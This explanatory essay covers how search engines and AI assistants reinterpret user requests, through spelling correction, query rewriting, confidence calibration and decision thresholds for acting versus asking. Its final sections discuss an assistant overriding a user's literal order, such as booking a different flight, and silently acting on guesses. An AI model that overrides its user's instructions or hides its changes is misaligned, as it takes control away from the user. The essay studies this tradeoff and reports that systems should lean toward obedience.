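# Silent and Suggested Reinterpretation of User Instructions

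## What it means to reinterpret an instruction

People often give software instructions that do not match what they want, because they mistype, half-remember a name or leave out a necessary detail. For example, a search engine may receive the same query, "CCN", from one person who mistyped CNN, the American news network, and from another who does want CCN, perhaps a small company or an abbreviation from their job.

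The literal request is the text exactly as the user typed or spoke it. The inferred intent is the system's estimate of what the user wanted. Suppose two people type "CCN" into a search engine, one looking for CNN and the other for something called CCN. Far more people look for CNN, so an engine that goes by popularity will probably infer CNN in both cases, which is right for the first person and wrong for the second.

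In silent reinterpretation, a system acts on its guess about what the user meant without telling them. A search engine does this when it returns pages about CNN and leaves the user to suppose that these are the results for "CCN". In disclosed reinterpretation, the system acts on its guess, tells the user, and offers a way back to the literal request. The engine returns the same pages under a line reading "Showing results for CNN", with a link that searches for "CCN" instead. In suggested reinterpretation, the system proposes its guess and acts on it only if the user accepts. The engine searches for "CCN" and puts "Did you mean: CNN" above the results. Search engines also use a mixed form that shows results for both readings on one page, often with a few for the guess at the top and the rest for the literal request below.

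Each form leaves a different person with the extra work:

| What the engine does | The person who meant CNN | The person who meant CCN |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the literal request | Has to spot the typo and search again | Gets the right results at once |
| Silent reinterpretation | Gets the right results, may never notice the typo | Has to work out that the engine changed the query, then find a way to stop it |
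| Disclosed reinterpretation | Gets the right results and learns of the typo | Clicks the link back, if they notice it |
| Suggested reinterpretation | Clicks the suggestion, if they notice it | Gets the right results and ignores the suggestion |
| Mixed form | Finds the right results at the top | Scrolls past results for CNN |

Silent and disclosed reinterpretation can produce the same list of pages. They differ in what the second person knows about the list, and so in how easily that person can override the change by going back to what they typed.

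### How search engines moved between the forms

Google at first searched for the words as the user typed them. Google's *25 biggest moments in Search, from helpful images to AI* dates the "Did you mean" link to 2001; before then, a search for "floorescent" mostly turned up pages with the same misspelling. The link left the decision with the user. In an example from the technical publisher O'Reilly, Google offered to search for "hydrocephalus" when a user typed "hydrocephelus", but still returned results for the original word. Bad guesses did little harm because the user could ignore them. On the tutorial site Google Guide, a user reported that Google suggested "Mistral" after they had correctly typed the name of a web designer, Mistrale.

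The suggestion could also teach users the correct spelling. Google (2007) described a blind person who knows place names only by ear. Typing "Taho" or "Rino" brought up "Tahoe" or "Reno", and the person learned the spelling. With silent correction, they would have found the pages without learning how the names were spelled.

In an early exception, Google automatically changed the spelling of misspelled queries that had no matches. The journalist Danny Sullivan recalls in Search Engine Land's *Disclosing When Queries Are Autocorrected* that he found this annoying and objected in 2002, as did others in the search and research fields. Google eventually dropped the practice, though Sullivan acknowledged that general users might not have minded it.

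Search Engine Roundtable's *Yahoo* (2005) compared how four search engines handled a misspelling of "jewellery" in October 2005. Yahoo replaced the word and displayed a notice. Ask and Google only suggested a correction. MSN did neither and returned almost 700,000 results for the misspelling.

The complaints of the mid-2000s were about unannounced changes. In one case that Sullivan discussed, a Google search for "oper labs" seemed to bring results for "opera labs", which a blogger took for automatic spelling correction. Sullivan found that the two queries had different numbers of matches and concluded that Google was more likely using stemming, which means searching for variations of a word as well as the word itself. Google had added stemming in late 2003. Even a specialist had to work out from the results what the engine had searched for. Sullivan did not object to automatic changes as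 long as the engine showed them.

Sullivan's model of good practice was Yahoo, which placed a line at the bottom of the page explaining that it had searched for more than the user typed, and that a plus sign would force an exact match. The notice had already helped William Atchison, who wrote online as "IncrediBill", understand that an automatic spelling change had removed him from Yahoo's results. Yahoo then fixed the problem. A wrong guess about a query can hurt the person searching and also the person whose name or page it hides.

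Google made a large change in 2009 because, it said, people ignored the "Did you mean" link even though it was red (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google's Enhanced "Did You Mean" Now Default*, 2009). After testing for about a month, Google began mixing results for both spellings, so a search for "matt cuttz" opened with two results for "matt cutts", followed by results for the original spelling.

Matt Cutts was a Google engineer who worked against web spam. His account of a company event that year, *What was new at Searchology?*, describes three grades of correction. The mildest was the red link at the top. A more aggressive feature, known internally as "Chameleon", put suggestions in the middle of the page. The most aggressive, "Spellmeleon", was the mixed form, which Google kept for cases where it really thought the user had made a mistake, such as "ipodd". In *Did You Mean Matt Cutts?* (2009),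 on the marketing blog Blind Five Year Old, Cutts said that Spellmeleon appeared only above some threshold of expected accuracy. He also liked it for a reason that had little to do with any one user's intent. Spammers built pages around common typos, and putting corrected results first meant that fewer people saw those pages.

People who had meant what they typed noticed quickly. A complaint published on the blog The Googlization of Everything (2009) described a search for "emotionml", the name of a markup language for describing emotions, that returned results for "emotion" on top. A commenter under Cutts's post reported that "conversion optimisation", the ordinary British spelling, triggered the feature on Google's British site. Another searched for a toolbar called WeFiBar and got results for "webinar". Cutts had recommended putting a plus sign before the word to override the feature,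 but this commenter reported that neither the plus sign nor quotation marks made any difference. When a different commenter wanted Google's more aggressive features to be optional, Cutts replied that most people are not power searchers and that Google has to help those who cannot always spell or type correctly.

In April 2010 Google went further and replaced the query in the clearest cases. The engineer Pandu Nayak explained in Google's *Search with fewer keystrokes and better spelling* (2010) that a search for "aiprt" would now go straight to results for "airport" when the system was highly confident, which saved the user a click. Google had just extended this to 31 languages. The Los Angeles Times' *Google steps up Search with localized suggestions, auto-correct* (2010) noted that Google kept the suggestion link for less certain cases.

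The mixed form also survived, and it spread beyond spelling. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Showing "Including Results For" Feature For Navigational Queries* (2016) found that by February of that year, a search for "face" included results for Facebook and a search for "pint" included results for Pinterest. Both are correctly spelled English words, so Google was guessing which website the person wanted to visit rather than only correcting text.

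### Google's rule for suggesting and correcting

In a 2021 explanation of how Search handles spelling, Google said that it asks "did you mean" when the system is "pretty sure" what the user wants, which is suggested reinterpretation. When the system is "very confident" that it has identified a misspelling, it automatically shows results for the correction. This is disclosed reinterpretation, because Google promises always to tell the user and to provide a way back to the original spelling. The rule does not include silent reinterpretation. Google gives no number for either level of confidence, and the right levels depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

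The rule covers many searches. Google estimated in the same explanation that one query in ten is misspelled, and it sees more than 10,000 variations of queries like "YouTube". The one-in-ten figure doesn't measure how many misspellings Google corrects without asking, or how often its corrections are wrong. It may well include correctly spelled queries, such as "CCN", if the system takes them for typos.

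Google applies a somewhat different standard when it judges its own results. Its human raters compare experimental versions of Search with the current one, and Google (2025) tells them to go by the user's intent when a query is obviously misspelled, as with "federal expres", but otherwise to "respect the query as written". So a rater should treat "john stuart" as a search for someone named John Stuart, even though the comedian Jon Stewart is very famous. For "micheal jordan", Google classes the basketball player Michael Jordan as an unlikely minor interpretation.

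By that standard, the person who typed "CCN" should get results for CCN as long as something has that name. But Google also tells users on a help page that its spell checker uses the most common spelling of a word "regardless of how you spell it". The guidelines are for scoring results and the help page is for reassuring people who spell badly, so they don't have to match exactly. Still, a system built on one would treat the second person quite differently from a system built on the other.

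### What Google discloses in 2026

Google promises a notice for spelling changes, but much reinterpretation falls outside that promise. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes a synonym system that matches "change laptop brightness" with a page about how to "adjust laptop brightness", and reports that the system significantly improves results in over 30% of searches. The help page adds that results may contain only some of the user's words, and that a search for jogging shoes can list pages that never mention jogging.

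Google discloses this only on request. A user can open a menu beside a result, choose "About this result", and read that terms related to the search appear on that page. To learn how the engine interpreted the whole query, the user has to piece it together from individual results. This is a milder version of the "oper labs" problem. Most people looking for jogging shoes will be content with running shoes, but the few who needed the exact word see no notice of the substitution at the top of the page.

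Google rewrites queries more when it produces AI answers. It now places AI Overviews, which are machine-written summaries, above many lists of results, and offers AI Mode as a separate conversational search. Both use what Google calls query fan-out, in which the model writes a set of related queries, runs them at the same time and draws on all the results. For "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", the extra queries might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". When Google introduced AI Mode in Britain, it said this happens "behind the scenes" on the user's behalf. Google has not disclosed how many queries a typical prompt produces, and Search Engine Journal describes outside estimates of 8 to 12 as unconfirmed.

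Fan-out is a form of query rewriting, which means replacing or expanding a request before the system processes it. It does not quite fit the older categories. The system still tries to answer the user's question, and the extra queries can cover several readings at once, which resembles the mixed form. But the mixed form kept the two sets of results visibly apart, and an AI Overview blends results into one summary. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, the help page for the feature, describes links to sources, feedback buttons and a filter that shows only web links. It does not describe any notice that the system changed or expanded the query, or any link back to the literal request.

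When AI answers react openly to a doubtful query, they behave more like a person in conversation. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, typed a string of nonsense and got an AI Overview that called it a possible typo or random keyboard input and invited him to explain what he needed. The older correction notices never really asked such clarifying questions. Google is testing others in AI Mode, including questions with several answers to select from, along with an option to refine the query (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode More Query Expansion Options*). In some languages, Google has also tried placing suggested queries above AI Overviews. Clicking one opens AI Mode with the suggestion as the prompt and leaves the search results unchanged (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overviews Query Refinement Bubbles*).

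An error in May 2026 showed that a system can misread a request without changing its wording. People who searched Google for the word "disregard", presumably to look up its meaning, got an AI Overview that replied as though they had told it to disregard something. One reply, reproduced in Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'*, began "No problem at all". The fault was inconsistent. On one journalist's phone, "disregard" triggered it but "ignore" did not. Google acknowledged to Android Authority that AI Overviews were misinterpreting some "action-related queries" and promised a fix (*Google's AI Overviews are so confused*, 2026). MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026) reported that Google's head of search later confirmed the explanation. Google did not tell these users that it had misread their searches, though the replies were odd enough to make the error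 apparent.

### When the system acts instead of listing pages

All of these mistakes led to a page that the user could look at and leave. The same guess has different consequences when an AI assistant sends, buys, deletes or writes things for the user. Suppose someone tells an assistant to send a confidential draft to CCN, a client, and the assistant assumes this is a typo and sends it to CNN. If it doesn't mention the change, the user may find out only when a journalist calls. If it reports the change afterwards, the user finds out sooner but still can't recall the message. Disclosed reinterpretation, as defined here, includes a way back to the literal request, which for some actions exists only before the assistant acts. Other actions may be reversible, since a purchase may be refundable and a deleted file may be in a backup. Writing raises a separate problem, because a wrong guess can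 end up in the middle of a long document or program that the user never reads closely, without a notice like the correction line on a search page.

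## How a system guesses what the user meant

The classic way to correct spelling is the noisy-channel method, which treats the typed text as a garbled copy of what the user meant to type and works backwards to the original. *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (Kernighan, Church and Gale, 1990) applied this kind of reasoning to typing after it was already in use in speech recognition.

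Church and Gale (1991), in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, explain how their program, CORRECT, handled a word that a spell checker had rejected. It first listed every known word that could have become the typed one through a single missing, extra or wrong letter, or through two swapped letters. For "acress", it found "actress", "cress", "caress", "access", "across" and "acres".

The program then estimated how common each candidate was in news agency text and how likely a person who meant to type that word was to make that particular slip. It multiplied the two estimates and divided each product by the total for all the candidates, so that the scores added up to 100%. For "winky", it gave 69% to "windy", 20% to "wink" and 2% to "kinky".

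The same method works for any intent:

P(intent | typed) ∝ P(typed | intent) × P(intent)

The left side is the probability that the user had a certain intent, given what they typed. The likelihood, P(typed | intent), is how often people with that intent type this string. The prior, P(intent), is how probable the intent is before the system looks at this request, and systems usually estimate it from popularity. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to" and is used because the formula leaves out the final division.

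### Working through "CCN"

Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), who worked on a commercial search engine's spelling corrector, give the "CCN" example in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*. They give no figures for it, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose 10,000 people use a search engine to look for CNN, and 0.1% of them, or 10 people, type "CCN" by mistake. Another five people want CCN and type it correctly. Of the 15 searches for "CCN", 10 are meant for CNN. A guess of CNN would therefore be right 67% of the time, but one person in three who typed "CCN" meant it.

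The formula gives the same result. For CNN, the prior is 10,000 in a million and the likelihood is 0.1%, so the product is 10 in a million. For CCN, the prior is 5 in a million and the likelihood is 100%, so the product is 5 in a million. The probability that the user meant CNN is therefore 10 / (10 + 5), or 67%.

The answer depends heavily on the slip rate:

| | 0.1% slip rate | 0.4% slip rate |
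|---|---|---|
| Want CNN, type "CCN" | 10 | 40 |
| Want CCN, type "CCN" | 5 | 5 |
| Probability of CNN | 67% | 89% |

In the second column, the same five people want CCN and type it just as carefully. Their share falls from one in three to one in nine only because other people make more typing mistakes.

Typing a rare request correctly only partly protects it from being reinterpreted. A likelihood can't exceed 100%, so CCN's score can't exceed its prior. 2,000 times as many people want CNN, and the 0.1% slip rate divides CNN's score by 1,000, so CNN is still twice as probable. CCN would win only if fewer than one in 2,000 of the people who want CNN typed CCN by mistake.

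People can't do much better with so little information. Li and colleagues note that a human judge may have no idea which of the two the user wanted. Church and Gale's judges were extremely reluctant to choose a correction until they could see a line or two of the surrounding text.

Li and colleagues therefore wanted the corrector to learn from clicks. For a week in late 2013, the engine ran an experiment on a small fraction of its users. It always used the top-ranked version of the query, randomly added some of the others, and recorded what people did next. This produced data on about 15 million result pages. A model trained on similar data beat the existing corrector in a two-week live test. In one case, it changed "umecka and zinc" to "umcka and zinc", a search about cold remedies. The old corrector had searched only for the misspelling.

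### Query logs in place of a dictionary

CORRECT handled only words that a spell checker had rejected. That is not enough for search, because people search for new names that no dictionary lists and type real words by mistake, such as "golf war" for "gulf war". Cucerzan and Brill (2004), in *Spelling correction as an iterative process*, used the search engine's own logs, so that any string people searched for often enough could serve as a correction, whether or not a dictionary contained it.

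In one query log, "albert einstein" appeared 4,834 times, "albert einstien" 525 times and "albert einstin" 10 times. The correct spelling is usually the most common, and mild misspellings are more common than bad ones. This let a spelling correction system correct a query in stages, moving each time to a similar but more probable string. It turned "anol scwartegger" into "arnold schwartnegger", then "arnold schwarznegger", and finally "arnold schwarzenegger".

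The system couldn't accept every frequent string as valid, because the misspelling "britny spears" was much more common than the correct query "bayesian nets". It also needed a rule against changing two neighbouring dictionary words at once, because otherwise "log wood" could become "dog food".

Cucerzan and Brill tested the system on 1,044 real queries. It agreed with human annotators on 67% of the 180 misspelled ones. Agreement fell to 53% without the query logs and to 61% without the dictionary. When the researchers treated all kinds of slips as equally likely, agreement was still 66%. The formula's prior mattered far more than its likelihood.

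The system also proposed changes to 131 of the 864 queries that both annotators considered valid, or about 15%. For example, it suggested replacing "2002 kawasaki ninja zx6e" with "zx6r", a more popular motorcycle. With a third and fourth month of logs, it fixed more misspellings but also changed more valid queries. Cucerzan and Brill were not very worried about this, since suggesting "cowboy ropes" to someone who wants "cowboy robes" may do little harm. That is reasonable for a suggestion, but much less so if the engine silently replaces the query.

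Some of the supposed errors may not have been errors. For example, the annotators decided that "gogle" meant "goggle", while the system suggested "google". To get closer to what users wanted, Cucerzan and Brill ran a second test on pairs of similar queries that the same person had typed in a row, such as "audio flie" and then "audio file". The system agreed with the annotators on 73% of these. This test leaves out people who gave up after the first query.

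Google's older method also depended on popularity. For a new misspelling, it tried replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard until it reached a popular term. In late 2020, Google announced a neural network that runs in under two milliseconds and has more than 680 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The network learns from rare and one-off misspellings, and the system now uses the whole query to choose a replacement. It can identify "average home cost" as the probable meaning of "average home coast", even though "coast" is a real word.

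Context can also help people with rare intentions. If someone types "CCN" with the name of the town where the small company is based, the town's name is evidence that they didn't mean CNN. The system lacks that evidence when someone types only "CCN".

### How language models rewrite queries

A noisy channel can undo a slip, but it can't supply a detail that the user left out. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, can rewrite a query that contains no mistake at all. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, compare three ways of doing this. The example rewrites below are invented:

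| Method | Possible rewrite of "jaguar speed" |
|---|---|
| Add keywords | jaguar speed car engine acceleration |
| Write a hypothetical answer | "Jaguar's fastest sports cars have powerful engines and…" |
| Paraphrase the query | How fast is a jaguar? |

With the first method, the engine searches for the extra words as well as the original ones. With the second, the model writes a short passage as if it were answering the question, and the engine looks for pages similar to that passage. The third method only rewords the request. In the version that Abe and colleagues tested, a large model wrote example paraphrases and a smaller model learned from them.

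The first two methods depend more on the model's knowledge than paraphrasing does. A hypothetical answer to a factual question often contains names, and search systems weight names heavily, so a wrong name can bring up the wrong pages. Answers to "how to" questions contain fewer names, so mistakes in them tend to do less harm. A paraphrase can also leave the meaning open, as "How fast is a jaguar?" does, while the other two rewrites in the table are about the car. Abe and colleagues found that rewriting generally helped with the popular meanings of an ambiguous query but worked less well for the rarer ones.

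In the table, the model chose the car over the animal without anyone calculating how many people want each. The model still has a prior, but it is spread across everything the model learned in training. An engineer therefore can't look it up in a single entry and adjust it, as they can with the number of searches for CCN in a query log.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Embers of Autoregression* how strongly this hidden prior can affect answers. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, tasks with only one right answer, where popularity should have made no difference. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. In a counting example, it correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common than 29 in ordinary text. This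 resembles the "CCN" error, in which the input is exact and the system still changes it to something more familiar.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so those percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the tendency persisted in at least one much-improved model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reported in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored higher but still did better when the task or the answer was probable. None of these tests involved guessing what a user wanted, but a model that favours familiar text when the answer is fixed will probably also do so when the request is open to interpretation.

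In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tried to make the guess explicit again, starting from the same formula. They use a language model to propose several possible intents, then a model to score how well each one fits the conversation. They acknowledge that there may be no trustworthy prior or likelihood to put into the formula. A system could use the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text, but typos and text length often distort these even when the meaning is the same.

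This approach has the same weakness as CORRECT, which could only choose among the words on its list. If the model never proposes the rare intent, scoring cannot select it.

### Is the model's confidence justified?

A system that acts on its guesses needs a reliable measure of confidence in them. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the guesses are right, so that 67% of those made with 67% confidence are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that calibration is a property of a whole set of guesses. In the first "CCN" calculation, an engine that assigns 67% confidence to CNN is perfectly calibrated, but if it always acts on that guess, it is wrong every time for the five people who want CCN.

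Language models can express confidence through the probabilities they assign to words, through statements such as "I am 80% sure", and through their behaviour. These can indicate different levels of confidence, so good calibration in one doesn't guarantee it in another.

To test calibration for inferred intent, researchers would have to record how sure a model is of its reading and then ask the user what they meant. Most recent evidence comes from related tasks. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If the same holds for interpreting requests, confidence figures will be least reliable for the hardest requests, where they matter most. But the wider evidence is mixed. *Uncertainty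 Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which sufficiently large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has AI agents report separate numbers for their confidence in the next action and for how much the user has left unspecified. This distinguishes a hard task from an unclear request. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was overconfident about its actions in every test, with an average gap between confidence and success of 24 to 66 percentage points. But success here means completing the task, and an agent can understand a request and still fail to carry it out.

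The second number comes closer to measuring confidence in an interpretation. Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks and told the agents to ask the user whenever they rated a request as missing at least one important detail. In household tasks that lacked an object or a location, GPT-5.1 asked about half the time, and it rarely asked when nothing was missing. In shopping tasks that lacked details such as colour, it asked only about 10% of the time, and most of its questions were about complete instructions. Each test had only 100 tasks, so the figures are rough. They also show only whether a rating crossed the threshold for asking, not whether a rating of, say, 0.7 is accurate.

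In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when a request has more than one meaning. When asked directly how ambiguous a question was, models scored between 52 and 67 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The researchers also had models list possible readings, merge those that meant the same thing and estimate how likely each was. For "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", the American bill is more likely than the Canadian or Australian one. This raised the average only to about 63. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test also measures only whether a model notices ambiguity, so a model could do well on it and still be far too confident in the reading it ranks as most likely.

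The way a system asks for the confidence figure also affects how accurate it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer they wrote themselves than in the same answer supplied by a user. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it made the confidence figure more accurate. An assistant that picks an interpretation and then rates it may have the same bias, although the study does not establish whether the effect extends to tasks without a clear right answer.

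A model that can recognise an ambiguous request may still not mention the ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models often identified ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but otherwise didn't reveal the uncertainty. The user then gets a single answer based on an assumption they can't see, which is silent reinterpretation. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes giving several answers, each labelled with the reading it assumes. The user can then pick the right one even if the model can't reliably tell which reading is most likely.

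## When acting on a guess is better than asking

Whether a system should act on a guess about what a user meant depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how much the user gains if it is right, and how much they lose if it is wrong. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) combines these three factors into a rule for when software should act on its own.

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, illustrated the rule with LookOut, an add-on for the email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something or check their calendar. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. At low probabilities LookOut did nothing, at medium ones it asked the user, and at high ones it opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in.

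### The threshold for acting

The model has four outcomes:

| | The user has the goal | The user does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts | Right action | Wrong action |
| The system does not act | Missed chance to help | User rightly left alone |

Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. In the "CCN" example, the user wants to find CNN. Acting means searching for CNN, and not acting means following the literal request.

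Let B be the benefit of a right action, compared with not acting for the same user. Let L be the loss from a wrong action, again compared with not acting. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, acting gains B with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. Acting is therefore better than not acting when

pB > (1 − p)L

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + B)

Horvitz calls this break-even probability p*. If a wrong action hurts as much as a right one helps, p* is 50%. If it hurts four times as much, p* is 80%.

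The threshold for acting depends on the situation, even when the probability stays the same. It rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted calendar window is then worse for them. It falls when the screen is large, because the window covers less of what the user is doing, and when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse for them.

### Adding a question

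LookOut could also ask the user, and Horvitz gave asking two utilities, one for users who have the goal and one for those who don't. In a simpler version, a question always reveals whether the user has the goal, and c measures the time it takes and the annoyance it causes. The system then acts only when the user has the goal, so asking is worth pB − c.

Asking is better than doing nothing when p > c/B. Acting is better than asking when the expected loss from a wrong action, (1 − p)L, is smaller than the burden of asking, c, which means p > 1 − c/L.

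Suppose B = 1, L = 4 and c = 0.2. The system should do nothing if the probability that its guess is right is below 0.20, ask if it is between 0.20 and 0.95, and act if it is above 0.95. If the system couldn't ask, it would act above 0.80. Being able to ask therefore makes it more cautious about acting, but also lets it offer help it would otherwise withhold. The range for asking shrinks as questions become more annoying, and disappears at c = 0.8.

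Real answers are less reliable than this, because people misread questions or click any option to dismiss them. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of AI agents that remember users' preferences, models a question as having a fixed penalty and an answer that is sometimes wrong. If one answer in 20 is wrong in the example above, and the system always follows the answer, the range in which asking is best narrows to between about 0.35 and 0.94. Most of the change is at the lower end, where few users have the goal and a mistaken "yes" leads to a wrong action.

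LookOut reduced the trouble that its questions and mistakes caused users. If the user ignored a question, it displayed an apology and disappeared after a while. If it couldn't work out which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week instead of picking a day. Horvitz recommended this kind of partial help because a user can finish an incomplete job more easily than they can undo a wrong one.

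### How disclosure changes the threshold

Horvitz advised designers to make bad guesses easy to reject, but his equations treat mistakes that users notice the same as those they miss. The extension below, which is not part of his model, treats them separately. Its numbers are invented, like those in the example above.

Suppose the user notices a wrong action with probability d and can undo it at cost r. If they don't notice, they suffer the full loss L. The expected loss from a wrong action is then

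dr + (1 − d)L

Suppose r is 0.3 and the other numbers stay the same. With disclosed reinterpretation, the user might notice 90% of mistakes, so d = 0.9 and the expected loss falls from 4 to 0.67. Acting now is then better than asking if the probability that the guess is right is above about 0.70. With silent reinterpretation, the user might notice only 10% of mistakes, so the expected loss is 3.63 and the threshold stays at about 0.94.

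The probability that the user meant CNN was 67% in one version of the "CCN" example and 89% in the other. At 89%, the engine should search for CNN without asking if it tells the user about the change, but should ask first if it wouldn't tell them. At 67%, it should ask in either case, although searching for CNN and telling the user is almost as good. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' algorithm for choosing between asking and acting uses similar logic, and often acts without asking when users can easily correct it.

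These figures leave out the burden of the notice, which everyone has to see, including people whose typo the engine fixed correctly. If seeing it is a loss of 0.01 for each user, the notice is worth showing unless the engine is more than about 99.7% sure. Silent reinterpretation is therefore sometimes justified, for example when a system corrects "teh" to "the", but it requires very high confidence or trivial losses. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of either, since users can't object to mistakes they never notice.

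### Questions and suggestions

In the model, the user must answer the question before anything happens. A suggestion such as "Did you mean: CNN" doesn't delay anyone, but people who wanted CNN may ignore it.

Suppose a suggestion costs every user 0.02, and half of those who want CNN notice it and click. Its value is then 0.5pB − 0.02. The table compares all the options, with the literal request as zero:

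| What the engine does | 67% likely to mean CNN | 89% likely to mean CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the literal request | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests CNN beside the literal results | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Asks before showing results | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Searches for CNN and says so | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Searches for CNN silently | −0.54 | 0.49 |

With these numbers, a suggestion is best when the probability is between 0.04 and 0.36, a question is best between 0.36 and 0.70, and disclosed reinterpretation is best above 0.70. If the engine can't ask questions, it should switch from suggesting to acting at about 0.56. Google follows a similar rule, suggesting a correction at one level of confidence and making it at a higher one.

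An experiment with a mock version of Outlook shows how much the harm from an error depends on the interface. For *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett built a scheduling assistant that highlighted sentences it classified as meeting requests. Users could click a highlight as a shortcut to a calendar entry. They tested two versions of the assistant, each of which was correct on 10 of 20 emails. One wrongly highlighted eight emails and missed two requests, while the other wrongly highlighted two and missed eight.

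The 325 participants in the analysis rated the version with more false alarms as about 13 percentage points more accurate and were more willing to use it, although the researchers had expected people to prefer the version with fewer. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that people preferred more false alarms because they could ignore a wrong highlight, whereas a missed request meant reading more carefully and filling in the appointment by hand.

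That result supports making suggestions, but it is little evidence about systems that act on their guesses. If the assistant had sent a meeting invitation for every false alarm, participants might well have reached the opposite conclusion. They were also handling old emails from the energy company Enron, so a mistake couldn't embarrass them in front of their own colleagues.

### Should a system do as it is told?

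So far, the only reason to follow the literal request has been that the system isn't sure enough of its guess. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a deeper reason: the system may be wrong about what kinds of things the user cares about.

The paper compares two robots, using "robot" to mean any autonomous system. One follows every order literally. The other treats orders as evidence of what the person cares about and takes the action that seems best given that evidence, even if the person ordered something else.

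The argument against literal obedience is that people give bad orders, and a robot that always obeys can never do better than its orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot does at least as well in expectation as the obedient one if it has a correct model of the person and acts on the average of what they might want given their orders. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person always gives the best order. The more mistakes someone makes, the more they eventually stand to gain from a robot that can overrule them, but the robot also takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are poorer evidence of it.

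The argument for obedience begins with cases where the assistant's model of the user's preferences is incomplete. Suppose an assistant that books flights assumes its user cares only about price and duration. The options are a two-hour flight for $100, a four-hour flight for $200, and a six-hour flight for $300. The user orders the four-hour flight because it leaves from an airport they can reach by train. No fixed weighting of price and duration would make that flight the best choice, even for someone who enjoys long or expensive journeys, so the assistant treats the order as a mistake and books a different flight.

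In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the considerations that mattered to the person from the robot's model. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant considerations made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that simply followed orders. A designer who is unsure what users care about should therefore include too many possibilities rather than too few. For "CCN", that means allowing for the chance that it names something new to the engine.

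The robot can also check for gaps in its model. In one version, it obeys the first ten orders whatever it thinks of them. For each order, it works out which preferences would best explain it, and whether someone with those preferences would have given it. If many orders still make no sense, its model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. This version did better than the original when considerations were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

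Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are good enough. The result applies best to an assistant that works for the same person for a long time. A search engine that receives "CCN" once, from a stranger, has almost no chance to learn what that person cares about. The robots in the model also can't ask questions, so they must either obey or overrule an order. A real assistant can ask about a puzzling order, and in the flight example the user would only have to mention the train.

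In a follow-up, *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) found a similar danger in reading too much into what people do. They imagine a robot watching someone walk on a pavement beside some grass. If the person is trying to teach the robot, staying off the grass strongly suggests that walking on it is forbidden. If the person is just going somewhere, staying off the grass is much weaker evidence of a rule. They prove that wrongly assuming someone is teaching does at least as much harm as wrongly assuming they aren't.

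They then tested this on the behaviour of 60 people in a simple grid game. Even when people had a reason to teach, the robot that expected teaching did no better than the one that didn't. A "literal" robot here doesn't look for hidden messages, but it doesn't necessarily follow every order. Still, a system that treats each odd word choice as a clue to a deeper purpose runs the same kind of risk.

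### Gains and losses differ between users

A system that uses one value of L for everyone will be too cautious with some users and too bold with others. Suppose a wrong page of results does ten times as much harm to one person who wanted CCN, 40 instead of the 4 in the example, perhaps because they have a deadline. Even with disclosure, the threshold for acting on a guess for them is about 95% rather than 70%. The engine can't distinguish this person from others who type the same three letters.

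The expected value also averages gains and losses across different people. At 89%, the average looks good, but the people who want CCN bear all the losses.

LookOut let users set the utilities, or set the two thresholds directly. Kocielnik and colleagues offered a slider for choosing between fewer and more detections, and in a first study, 87% of the people who saw it moved it. They may have wanted a different balance of errors, or they may just have been trying out the slider.

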